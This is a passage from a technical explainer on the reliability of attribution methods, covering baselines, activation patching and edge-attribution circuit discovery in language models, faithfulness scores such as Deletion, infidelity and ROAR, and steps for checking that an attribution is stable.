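The mask token is a better baseline for models such as BERT and RoBERTa. These models are trained to predict masked tokens, so a sentence with one masked word resembles their training data, but a sentence made only of masks does not, because most of the text stays visible during training. The model also predicts the hidden word from its neighbours, much as SHAP's conditional rule fills in absent features, so a word that is easy to predict from context may get little credit.

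Most autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, have no trained mask symbol. People often pad GPT-2's inputs with its end-of-text token, but that token separated documents in the training data. Developers could train a model further with a mask symbol, but the attributions would then explain the retrained model rather than the original.

The last two rows use counterfactual baselines, which are real texts that differ from the input in one respect. They give opposite results because each compares the input with a different text. The input differs from "quite good" only in the word "not", so "not" gets the whole difference of −2. Counterfactual baselines work neatly when both texts have the same number of tokens in matching positions. Otherwise someone has to align the texts, which can change the baseline, as it did for Achara and colleagues.

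### Attributing an output to parts of the model

Researchers also use counterfactual texts to find out which parts of a model produce an answer. Most language models are transformers, which are built mainly from attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLPs process the information at each position. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input, so a connection, or edge, runs from each component to the later ones. A circuit is a small set of components and edges responsible for a particular behaviour.

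Indirect object identification (IOI) is a common test case. In an example from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and concepts, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The original is the clean prompt, and the altered version is the corrupted prompt.

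Activation patching runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces one component's output, its activation, with the value from the corrupted run. Let $x$ be the clean prompt, $x_c$ the corrupted one and $M_e$ the activation of component $e$. The component's score is

$$S(e) = Y\big(x, M_e(x_c)\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big),$$

where $Y$ is often the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". The score is negative if the component helped the model choose "Mary".

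Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a data set, and counterfactual ablation takes the value from another input, as in the example. Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit difference on the clean prompt, 3 on average and −1 on the corrupted prompt. Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation then lower the clean prompt's logit difference by 4, 1 and 5 points respectively. All three figures are exact, so more data wouldn't make them agree.

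Some researchers prefer counterfactual ablation because it uses only activations that the component produces on actual prompts. But it can still create unrealistic combinations, since one head's activations come from a different prompt than the rest. The corrupted prompt also determines what the researcher measures. Mueller and colleagues note that replacing a name in the IOI sentence with a random one tests whether the model ranks the right name above a random one, which is easier than finding the indirect object.

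Most settings here have a counterpart in the methods for input features.

| Setting for circuits | Counterpart | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | baseline in IG | the question |
| Type of ablation | removal rule in SHAP | the question |
| Heads, whole MLPs or single neurons | superpixels in LIME | the question |
| Number of interpolation points | steps in IG | accuracy |
| Number of prompts | background rows in SHAP | accuracy |

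### Integrated gradients inside the model

Exact patching needs at least one run of the model per edge and prompt, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores at once from the gradient at the clean prompt. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts instead. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, give its score for an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

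$$s(u \to v) = \big(a_u^{\text{corr}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}\big)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{a_v} Y\,\Big|_{\,x_c + \frac{k}{m}(x - x_c)} .$$

Here $a_u$ is the activation of $u$, and the gradient is with respect to the input $v$ receives from $u$. The corrupted prompt is the baseline, and the $m$ points between the prompts' embeddings are the samples. With $m = 1$, the only point is the clean prompt, so the formula reduces to EAP. The sign is the opposite of IG's because the formula estimates the change from clean to corrupted.

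Averaging gradients helps when the output has flattened out at the clean prompt, because a single gradient there misses most of the change. Mueller and colleagues use five points, following the paper that introduced EAP-IG, while IG usually takes 20 to 300 steps.

EAP-IG can still differ from exact patching, even with more points. Suppose two heads can each supply the name, one as a backup for the other, and the metric is $a + b - ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are their activations. Both activations rise evenly from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one. The table gives the credit each head receives, ignoring the sign.

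| Measurement | Credit for each head |
|---|---|
| Put the corrupted value into the clean run | 0 |
| Put the clean value into the corrupted run | 1 |
| EAP | 0 |
| EAP-IG, 5 points | 0.4 |
| EAP-IG, unlimited points | 0.5 |

Removing one head from the clean run changes nothing because the other head still supplies the name. Restoring one head in the corrupted run recovers the whole answer. EAP-IG approaches a value halfway between these two effects. With five points, its error is 0.1, which more points would remove, but the other differences arise because the methods measure different things.

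### How the type of ablation changes benchmark scores

MIB tests how well each method's ranking of edges recovers a model's behaviour. The test keeps the highest-ranked edges, from 0.1% up to all of them, and applies counterfactual ablation to the rest. The score reported here is the average distance between the kept circuit's behaviour and the full model's. A score of 0 is perfect, and random rankings average 0.72.

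| Model and task | EAP, mean ablation | EAP, counterfactual ablation | EAP-IG, counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Average of all 11 combinations | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

On average, changing the type of ablation made much more difference than using five gradients instead of one. But the extra gradients helped a lot on Qwen and made the result slightly worse on the science questions.

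Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to do well because the test uses it. They also trained a small model to contain a known IOI circuit, so they could compare the rankings with the true edges without using ablation in the evaluation. The order reversed on this model. EAP ranked an edge from the true circuit above an edge outside it with probability 0.78 using mean ablation and 0.73 using counterfactual ablation. This is only one small model, but the result suggests that part of counterfactual ablation's advantage in the table comes from matching the test.

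Exact patching wasn't always best either. It scored 0.02 for IOI on GPT-2 Small but 0.49 on Qwen, where it did far worse than either gradient method. Because exact patching is slow, Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for it, which adds noise. They also point out that measuring edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed together, as with the two heads above.

### One gradient or several

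Averaging gradients along a path improved on a single gradient by more when MIB ranked whole components instead of edges. Averaging over five points improved the mean score over the same 11 combinations from 0.39 to 0.32 (lower is better). In the model with the known circuit, the chance of ranking a true edge above a false one rose from 0.30 (worse than random) to 0.62.

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) explain how both kinds of score relate to their method, which learns a ranking of components through training. The method gives every component a score. Each training step picks a random circuit size, mixes clean and corrupted activations so that highly ranked components stay closer to their clean values, and adjusts the scores to preserve the clean answer.

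The first gradient in this training is a single-gradient attribution, computed on partly corrupted activations and shifted by a constant. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores match a shifted version of IG that weights each part of the path according to the distribution of circuit sizes. Further training moves the scores away from both.

Arora and colleagues compared the resulting rankings on MIB's tasks. The rankings from the gradient methods that performed poorly differed from the learned ranking mainly on MLPs and matched it much more closely on attention heads. Someone who looks only at attention heads could therefore miss most of the difference.

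They also tried choosing small circuit sizes more often during training. This improved results for small circuits but lowered the benchmark's main score, which gives large circuits more weight. This changes the question, because the ranking should now prioritize different circuits. Taking gradients at uniformly random points along IG's path, as Expected Gradients does, changes only the noise, because the expected score stays the same.

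### How much do circuits vary?

After scoring the edges, a researcher finds the circuit for a task by combining each edge's scores over many prompts and keeping the top edges. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the resulting circuit varies with the prompts and the settings.

The experiments used GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The three tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt.

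Méloux and colleagues first computed exact patching scores for every edge of GPT-2 Small on IOI and Greater-Than. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean, while with EAP it often exceeded the mean. The exact scores contain no approximation error, so their variation, which Méloux and colleagues call instability, shows that an edge matters more for some prompts than for others. The additional relative variation under EAP comes from the approximation.

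With enough prompts, the average is reliable even when scores vary widely from prompt to prompt. With 100 independent prompts, the average would typically be off by about 5% for the exact scores, and by 10% for an EAP score whose standard deviation equals its mean. These errors matter most near the cutoff, where two edges with similar scores can swap ranks.

Méloux and colleagues tested the whole procedure by drawing 100 new data sets from the original prompts, with replacement, and finding a circuit for each. They also repeated the search with newly generated prompts and with paraphrases. The table shows the average Jaccard index between the edges of two circuits from the same test, for the five cases that had all three tests.

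| Model and task | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did, which is odd because new prompts also add sampling noise. The tests may have used data that differed in other ways. For IOI on the base Llama model, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts in the resampling test but only 15% in the test with new prompts.

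Resampling doesn't seem to have caused the resampled circuits' high error, which Méloux and colleagues take as a sign that the circuits don't generalise. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the circuits from the original prompts had errors of 20%, 69% and 75% on the three tasks, and the resampled ones averaged 21%, 69% and 75%, even though the selected edges changed a lot.

The size of a circuit also affects the Jaccard index. Replacing one edge lowers the index to 0.75 in a circuit of seven edges, but only to 0.93 in a circuit of 28. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should score at least 0.8 under resampling to be called stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task they report, only verb agreement on GPT-2 Small met this threshold, with a score of 1.00. The circuit found for it with the original prompts had a single edge.

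### The circuit that shared three edges

Méloux and colleagues then kept the data fixed and changed the settings. For each task, they computed seven circuits and compared each with the group's median circuit. These are five of the seven circuits for Greater-Than on the instruction-tuned Llama. The number of shared edges can be calculated from the circuits' sizes and the Jaccard index.

| Method, combination over prompts, ablation | Edges | Jaccard with median circuit | Shared edges |
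|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, sum, mean | 28 | 1.000 | 28 |
| EAP-IG, sum, counterfactual | 16 | 0.571 | 16 |
| EAP, sum, counterfactual | 23 | 0.417 | 15 |
| EAP-IG, sum, separate mean for each position | 33 | 0.298 | 14 |
| EAP-IG, median, counterfactual | 10 | 0.086 | 3 |

The most striking case is the last row, where changing the ablation from mean to counterfactual and the combination from sum to median left only three edges in common with the median circuit. In the second row, where only the ablation changed, all 16 edges also belong to the median circuit, and the index is only 0.571 because the median circuit is larger. Most of the disagreement therefore appeared when the median replaced the sum.

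The sum and the median can rank edges differently. Suppose one edge scores 0, 0 and 9 on three prompts and another scores 2, 2 and 2. The sum ranks the first edge higher (9 against 6), and the median ranks the second higher (2 against 0). The sum is better for finding edges with a large total effect, and the median for finding edges that matter on a typical prompt. Using more prompts would make each ranking more precise but would not make the two agree.

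EAP and EAP-IG with the same ablation and sum differ in accuracy, because EAP is EAP-IG with a single point. Another variant in the study averages only the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts, which is the trapezoid rule with one interval. On IOI, its circuit shared one edge with the median circuit, for a Jaccard index of 0.071. Such differences should shrink as the number of points grows. The variant of EAP-IG that interpolates a component's activations instead of the prompts' embeddings follows another path, so its scores can still differ when many points are used.

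All five Greater-Than circuits with counterfactual ablation had an error of 20%, though they had between 10 and 23 edges each. The error hardly depended on which edges a circuit contained, but it rose to 41% when the ablation used a separate mean for each position. This suggests that the test mostly measured the effect of ablating everything outside the circuit, so the equal errors are weak evidence that very different circuits explain the model equally well.

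Méloux and colleagues also created corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings, at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. On GPT-2 Small, the overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. They explain that raising the amplitude changes what is measured, from which components respond to small disturbances to which respond to large ones. Changing SmoothGrad's noise level likewise changes what a saliency map measures. Two random draws at the same amplitude, however, differ only by noise.

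Parts of the result stayed the same even when several settings varied at once. Varying them produced 330 circuits for Greater-Than on GPT-2 Small, but together these circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges. Four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and the most common one appeared in 91.5%. A researcher could report those four edges with more confidence than any single full circuit.

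### Whole components and single neurons

The choice of units also affects how consistent a circuit looks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for five models on six tasks, using 1,000 examples per task. They kept the highest-scoring 10% of units for each example and defined the task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of the examples. They then measured how much of each example's circuit was included in the task's circuit.

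| Units | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The figures are medians. RelP replaces the gradient with a different rule for passing credit back through the layers. Most of a task's circuit reappeared from one example to the next when the circuit was made of whole components, but almost none of it did when it was made of single neurons.

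One explanation for the consistency of the larger units is that circuits for different tasks contained many of the same MLPs. Removing another task's circuit therefore hurt accuracy nearly as much as removing the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points for EAP-IG. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task. Li and Subramani used zero ablation for these tests and report that their conclusions also held with mean ablation.

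Neuron reuse may be low because different examples of a task depend on different neurons, just as exact patching scores vary between prompts. EAP-IG with few interpolation points also adds estimation error, and the reuse figures don't separate these two effects. Running one example with more points would show how much its list of neurons changes when the prompt stays the same.

In one comparison, the choice of method affected the circuit more than the task did. For whole components, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Two random selections of a tenth of the components would have an index of about 0.05. The two methods used the same prompts but different rules for assigning credit, so their circuits differ mostly because the methods measure different things.

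### Finding circuits without a corrupted prompt

Zhang and colleagues try to do without the corrupted prompt. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, uses 100 prompts per task with five paraphrases each. It calculates how the loss changes with the model's weights and averages these gradients over the paraphrases. In each layer, it groups the gradients for all attention heads together and treats the MLP separately, then uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions that the prompts share. It keeps enough directions to cover 95% of the sum of the squared singular values. A head ranks highly if the gradients in its layer agree across prompts and its own weights contribute strongly to the shared directions.

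Averaging over paraphrases reduces one source of noise, but the amount of noise depends on the task. For one version of verb agreement, the gradients of two paraphrases were 13% as far apart as the average gradients of two different prompts. For a task about the colours of objects, the figure was 81%.

The method matched or beat the EAP family on tests with GPT-2 Small. On IOI, its ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to a 26-head circuit that earlier researchers had identified, and EAP-IG did equally well. Rankings based only on the size of the same gradients did worse, so the shared directions seem to carry useful information.

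These results measure how well the rankings locate important heads, not how stable the rankings are across sets of prompts. The test still uses corrupted prompts, and on most tasks the loss still compares a right answer with a wrong one, so the comparison still depends partly on the choice of answers. The method also measures the effect of small changes to the weights rather than the effect of replacing activations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the set of paraphrases, the 95% threshold and the grouping by layer are design choices whose effects need more study.

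## Can an evaluation score show which setting is right?

A user with several attributions for one prediction could score each for faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what the model computes, and keep the setting that scores best. But nobody knows the correct attribution for most models, so the usual tests change the input and check whether the output changes as the attribution predicts. The user then also has to choose replacement values or a perturbation range for the test.

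### Deletion and Insertion

Deletion replaces the features with a fill, starting with the highest-scoring one, and adds up the model's outputs after each step. A low total is good because it means the output fell early. Insertion starts with an input made entirely of the fill and restores the features in the same order, and a high total is good.

The lender's model, $2x_1 + 5x_2 + 1$, has two features, so only two orders are possible. The table gives both scores for the applicant at (4, 2), using either zeros or the average applicant's values as the fill.

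| Fill | Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | job first | 10 | 30 |
| (0, 0) | income first | 12 | 28 |
| (3, 3) | job first | 46 | 36 |
| (3, 3) | income first | 39 | 43 |

Integrated Gradients (IG) with a zero baseline gives (8, 10), which puts the job first. With the average applicant as the baseline, it gives (2, −5), which puts income first. Each attribution scores better than the other when the test's fill matches its baseline, so if the lender used Deletion to choose between the baselines, her choice of fill would decide the result. Subtracting Deletion from Insertion, as some benchmarks do, doesn't fix this. The job-first order still scores higher with the zero fill (20 to 16) and lower with the average fill (−10 to 4).

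In any linear model, replacing feature $i$ with a fill value $b_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. The best replacement order therefore ranks features by that quantity, which is also their IG score with baseline $b$.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that IG with a zero baseline, occlusion and RISE all produce the best order when the test fills features with zero. They also claim that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, but their proof has a sign error. Such noise raises a feature by 0.5 on average. For the lender's applicant, the gradient (2, 5) ranks the job above income, but changing the job first gives an expected Deletion score of 44, which is worse than the 42.5 from changing income first. The broader conclusion that the best attribution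 depends on the fill still holds.

### Eleven fills for one image classifier

Picard and colleagues then tested whether the fill matters as much for a real network. They scored 14,000 explanations of ResNet-50's predictions on ImageNet photographs, using eleven fills:

- single colours: zero, a random colour, the data set's mean, the photograph's own mean and the median
- noise: uniform or normal
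- the photograph's own pixels, shuffled across the whole image or only locally
- the photograph with its frequency components scrambled, in either strength or position

The Deletion ranking of the attribution methods changed greatly with the fill, so someone could look for a fill that favoured their preferred method. The Insertion ranking was much more stable, which might seem a reason to use Insertion instead.

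Picard and colleagues argue against this. At each step, they measured how far the altered image was from the nearest training image, using the network's internal features rather than raw pixels. On average, about 80% of the Insertion score came from off-distribution images, whereas most of the Deletion score came from images closer to the training data. Insertion starts with an image that is all fill, so attributions score well if they quickly make it recognisable to the network. The ranking may be stable because this task is the same for every fill, not because the ranking identifies the most faithful attribution.

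Stability also depended on the network. On a vision transformer, with 6,000 explanations and nine fills, Deletion was as unreliable as before and Insertion was less stable than on ResNet-50. Symmetric Relevance Gain, which subtracts Deletion from Insertion and was meant to reduce the dependence on the fill, also gave different rankings for different fills. An earlier study had found it fairly stable, but Picard and colleagues note that that study did not include fills that remove a lot of information.

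### Removing information without creating strange images

Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove the information in the covered region and keep the image similar to the training data. They measured removal by how far the network's logits fell as the fill covered more of the image. None of the existing fills did well on both measures, and those that removed more information generally produced images further from the training data.

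A fill that looks empty to a person can also carry information for the network. When ResNet-50 was given images made entirely of fill, it assigned high probabilities to particular classes for several of them.

A generative network could fill the gap with more natural content, but, as with LIME and occlusion, it may restore what the test removed. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it and the test deletes the snow, the generator is likely to paint more snow. The classifier's output then hardly changes, so an attribution that correctly highlighted the snow gets a poor score.

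Their alternative is to compute a fill for each network. An optimiser searches for an image that makes all the activations entering the network's last layer zero, so that only that layer's constants determine the output. To keep the image fairly natural, it fixes the strength of each frequency at the data set's average and changes only the positions of the patterns:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\,\big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

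Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to its last layer, $r$ holds the fixed strengths, $\varphi$ holds the positions and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into an image. The resulting fill removed more information than the existing fills while staying closer to the training data.

This makes it a reasonable candidate for Deletion tests, but the evidence covers only the two properties it was designed to have. Picard and colleagues don't show that it ranks attributions correctly. To show that, they would need a model whose true reliance on its inputs is known. Zero activation is also only one definition of "no information". In a linear model, the last layer receives the input directly, so without the frequency constraint the method would return an all-zero input. What that input means, and therefore which order is best, would depend on whether the lender had standardised her data.

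### Infidelity

Infidelity compares the size of the model's reaction with the size the attribution predicts. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for a random change $I$, which they subtract from the input:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The scores $\phi$, like gradients, are per unit of change in the input. Multiplying them by the change gives the predicted drop in output, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction. For the lender's model, the weights (2, 5) have an infidelity of zero whatever changes the test uses.

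No single slope fits every change to a curved model's input. In the earlier example of $x^3 - x$ at 0, if the changes are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the slope with the lowest infidelity is $3s^2 - 1$. LIME's slope and SmoothGrad's average gradient have the same formula.

| Slope | Infidelity with $s = 0.2$ | Infidelity with $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 0.0004 | 14.3 |
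| +2 | 0.33 | 6.0 |

The negative slope has the lower infidelity for small changes, and the positive slope has the lower infidelity for large ones. A LIME user who chose a kernel width by infidelity would therefore get the width that matched the size of the changes in the test. The negative slope's best score is much lower than the positive slope's because the outputs vary much less for small changes, so the lower score is not a reason to prefer it.

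Yeh and colleagues prove the general result. The attribution with the lowest infidelity is a weighted average of IG attributions over the changes used in the test. Several familiar methods turn out to be optimal for a particular kind of change:

| Change to the input | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| a tiny change to one feature | plain gradient |
| one feature set to zero | occlusion of single features |
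| random groups of features set to zero, with Kernel SHAP's weights | Shapley values with a zero baseline |
| all features moved to one fixed baseline | any attribution that satisfies completeness |

In the last three rows, multiplying each score by its feature's change gives the usual attribution. The last row shows that infidelity can also fail to distinguish attributions. For the shop's revenue of 6 and a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions (3, 3), (6, 0) and (0, 6) all have an infidelity of zero.

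In their experiments, the best-scoring method also depended on the perturbations. When they removed random squares from images of handwritten digits, the attribution designed for that test had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for SHAP and 1.88 for IG. When they used SHAP's own perturbations, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

Choosing the most stable attribution instead wouldn't solve the problem. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that gives the same scores for every input is perfectly insensitive to input changes but carries no information about the model. But they find that moderate smoothing can improve both infidelity and sensitivity. In one test on the digits, SmoothGrad lowered the infidelity of plain gradients from 4.12 to 1.84 and reduced their sensitivity.

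### How much room there is for a favourable result

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, deliberately looked for evaluation settings that favoured a chosen method. They compared plain gradients, Kernel SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit backwards through a network's layers. Their score works like Deletion, so lower is better. These are the results for 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST data set:

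| Method | Filled with uniform noise | Filled by blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradients | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moved from last place to first when the fill changed from noise to blur, although plain gradients stayed ahead of Kernel SHAP. Both fills are common in published evaluations, and a reader who saw results for only one would have no reason to suspect that the ranking depends on the fill.

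Wickstrøm and colleagues tested 18 combinations of fill, number of pixels removed per step and whether to normalise the scores. On chest X-rays, each of the three methods ranked first under at least one combination, though Kernel SHAP led only narrowly, by 19.55 to 19.95.

They suggest ranking the methods under every combination and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a favourable setting, but somebody still has to decide which combinations to include, and the ranks depend on which other methods are compared. Averaged over four data sets, LRP got 0.29 and Kernel SHAP 0.31 (lower is better), with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.31, so the results are too close to call either method better. If two fills are used for different questions, as the lender's are, the average rank can't be used to answer either one.

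### Counting the direction of the change

The deletion test assumes that the output falls when a feature with a high attribution score is replaced. This assumption is wrong for gradients, whose sign shows whether the output rises or falls when the feature increases. If the test replaces the applicant's two years in the job with the average of three, her score rises by 5. This lowers the deletion result for the gradient (2, 5), although the gradient correctly predicts exactly this rise.

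Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, correct for this by using the sign of each feature's score and the direction in which the test moved the feature. A change in output counts in an attribution's favour if it goes in the direction the attribution predicted. They tried seven methods on credit records and photographs of skin lesions, using a linear model and a neural network for each data set. They tested 4,744 configurations of the methods' settings in all.

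The linear models are a useful check because the gradient is known to describe their local behaviour correctly. The gradient did hardly better than random attributions on the undirected score, but clearly better on the directed one. On the linear credit model, however, a version of SHAP often did worse than random attributions on the directed score. SHAP explains the difference from a baseline, so a poor score on a local test doesn't make it wrong. Iselborn and colleagues recommend using both scores, one for each kind of attribution, so the user has to decide which kind they need before choosing a score.

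The directed score is deterministic, so it avoids the sampling error that infidelity gets from its random samples. With 20 steps in each direction, it needed 40 runs of the skin-lesion network per image, compared with 640 for infidelity, and its median running time was about a tenth as long. The directed score can still depend on the number of steps and on the use of feature means as replacement values.

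The two scores can also rank settings differently. Low infidelity and a high directed score are good, so agreement would have produced a negative rank correlation between them. Across 729 configurations of LIME on the credit network, the correlation was 0.70. On the linear skin-lesion model, some LIME configurations that filled removed parts with the data set's mean did better on infidelity, while filling them with the photograph's own mean did better on the directed score. Iselborn and colleagues prefer the photograph's mean because it is more local. That is a reasonable argument for someone with a local question, but it depends on what that person wants to explain rather than on the score.

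### Retraining after removal

Off-distribution inputs affect all of these tests. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop came from the altered images being unlike the training data rather than from missing information.

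The RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) test removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy counts as a sign of a better attribution. The test still fills in the removed pixels, but the new networks can learn that the fill carries no information. ROAR requires a lot of computation. The full study trained five networks on each of 540 altered data sets.

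Plain gradients and IG did no better than random rankings on any of the three image collections. SmoothGrad didn't help, but squaring the gradients before averaging them improved the results by a large margin. Squaring a single map moved it slightly above random. A squared map ranks pixels by the size of their attributions and ignores the sign, so a user has to decide how to rank pixels before blaming the baseline or the noise level for a poor result.

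ROAR measures what a new model can learn from the remaining data, which can differ from what the original model used. For example, the lender's model reads only the payslip. If ROAR removes the payslip, the new model learns to use the matching tax return and is just as accurate. The payslip then looks unimportant, although the original model used nothing else. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and suggest removing different shares of the input to look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

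ROAR also favours certain shapes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each image in a collection of bird photographs. Neither used any information from the model. The retrained network had an accuracy of 71% when scattered random pixels were removed and 28% when one random rectangle was removed. The rectangle would count as a far better explanation under ROAR, although both removals were random.

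They then blurred existing attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, but it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved results in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce other biases. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had found a similar effect on small images, where its own method matched the ROAR results of two smoother methods once its maps were smoothed.

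Blurring may average out noise and make the important region easier to find, even though it adds no information, so these results don't prove that it makes a map worse. But someone using ROAR to choose SmoothGrad's noise level or the size of an occlusion patch can't tell whether a setting scored best because the map highlighted the right pixels or because the map was smoother. Song and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how smooth the maps are alongside their ROAR scores.

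### Models whose reliance is known

The most direct test uses a model known to rely on a particular part of its input. Yeh and colleagues made images with a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one model that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption, and confirmed this by testing each model on one half at a time. The caption model, for example, was 98% accurate with the caption alone and 50% accurate with the picture alone.

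Sixteen people then looked at attributions and guessed which half each model had used.

| Attribution | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| IG | 0.35 | 53% |
| Designed for the test | 0.00 | 88% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so only the last attribution helped people much. Lower infidelity went with better guesses here, but each percentage is based on just 32 answers. The method with the best result also had an advantage, because its perturbations removed either the left or the right half of the picture, matching the two possible answers. With an ordinary photograph, users don't know the possible answers in advance.

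A model can rely on a feature that is uninformative by itself. If one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, a model can subtract the second from the first to recover the signal. Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four depended on the label. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when they removed the other 12 features first, and they took this as a failure of the test without retraining. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, so the model could have used the other 12 to cancel it. The quick fall may therefore have correctly reflected what the original model relied on, while ROAR correctly showed that a new model could manage without those features.

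If it is known which features a model uses, tests can expose settings that miss one of them or highlight a feature the model ignores. Such tests can also correct a benchmark. In the small language model with a known circuit, mean ablation beat counterfactual ablation, which the main benchmark had favoured. But a result on a small, purpose-built model may not hold for a large one that nobody fully understands. And when a model uses several features together, as the shop's revenue formula does, knowing which ones it uses doesn't determine how to divide the credit among them.

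## How can a practitioner check that an attribution is stable?

An evaluation score can't choose a baseline or a removal rule, so practitioners have to choose them from the question they want to answer. They can then check which of their conclusions depend on that choice. The checks work best in this order:

1. Write down the question, and choose the settings that suit it before looking at any attribution.
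2. Take more samples or steps until the individual scores stop changing.
3. Recompute the attribution with other settings that would also suit the question.
4. Report the claims that hold under all of these settings, and name the setting for any claim that doesn't.

### Choosing the baseline first

Someone who tries three baselines on a photograph of a dog and keeps the one whose map best outlines the dog is picking the map they expected to see. If the classifier relied on the grass instead, this choice would hide it. Choosing the baseline before seeing any maps prevents this kind of selection.

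Stating the question precisely often determines which baseline to use. To explain why an applicant scored three points less than the average applicant, for example, the baseline is the average applicant. Finding out what would happen if she earned slightly more requires no baseline, because a gradient or a second run of the model gives the answer.

Other questions leave several settings open. In "Why did she score less than a typical customer?", the typical customer could be the mean applicant, the median applicant or a sample of existing customers. The practitioner should now list only the options that fit the question. An applicant with no income and no job isn't a typical customer, so a different result for that baseline wouldn't show that the attribution is unstable.

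### Reducing the estimation error

Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but not more accurate. For LIME and Kernel SHAP, the practitioner should run the method with several seeds and, if the background rows are a sample, draw new ones for each run. Ten runs with the same top feature suggest that the ranking is stable but don't prove it. If each run had a 25% chance of putting another feature first, all ten would still agree about 6% of the time.

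The spread between runs also shows how many more samples to take. If a score's standard deviation across runs is 0.04, reducing that to 0.01 takes about 16 times as many samples, because the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

Integrated Gradients (IG) has no random seed, so the equivalent check is to double the number of steps and compare the individual scores. The completeness error is also worth checking, although it tests only the sum of the scores.

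How accurate attribution scores need to be depends on the claim they support. If two features' scores differ by 0.08, an error of less than 0.04 in each can't reverse their order. The sign of a score is reliable if the error is smaller than the score's absolute value.

Sarpong and Commey suggest similar steps for two methods that disagree. The practitioner first checks that both explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their removal rules and baselines and measures each method's error against a run with more samples. A study should report a disagreement between the methods themselves only if these match.

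### An invented example

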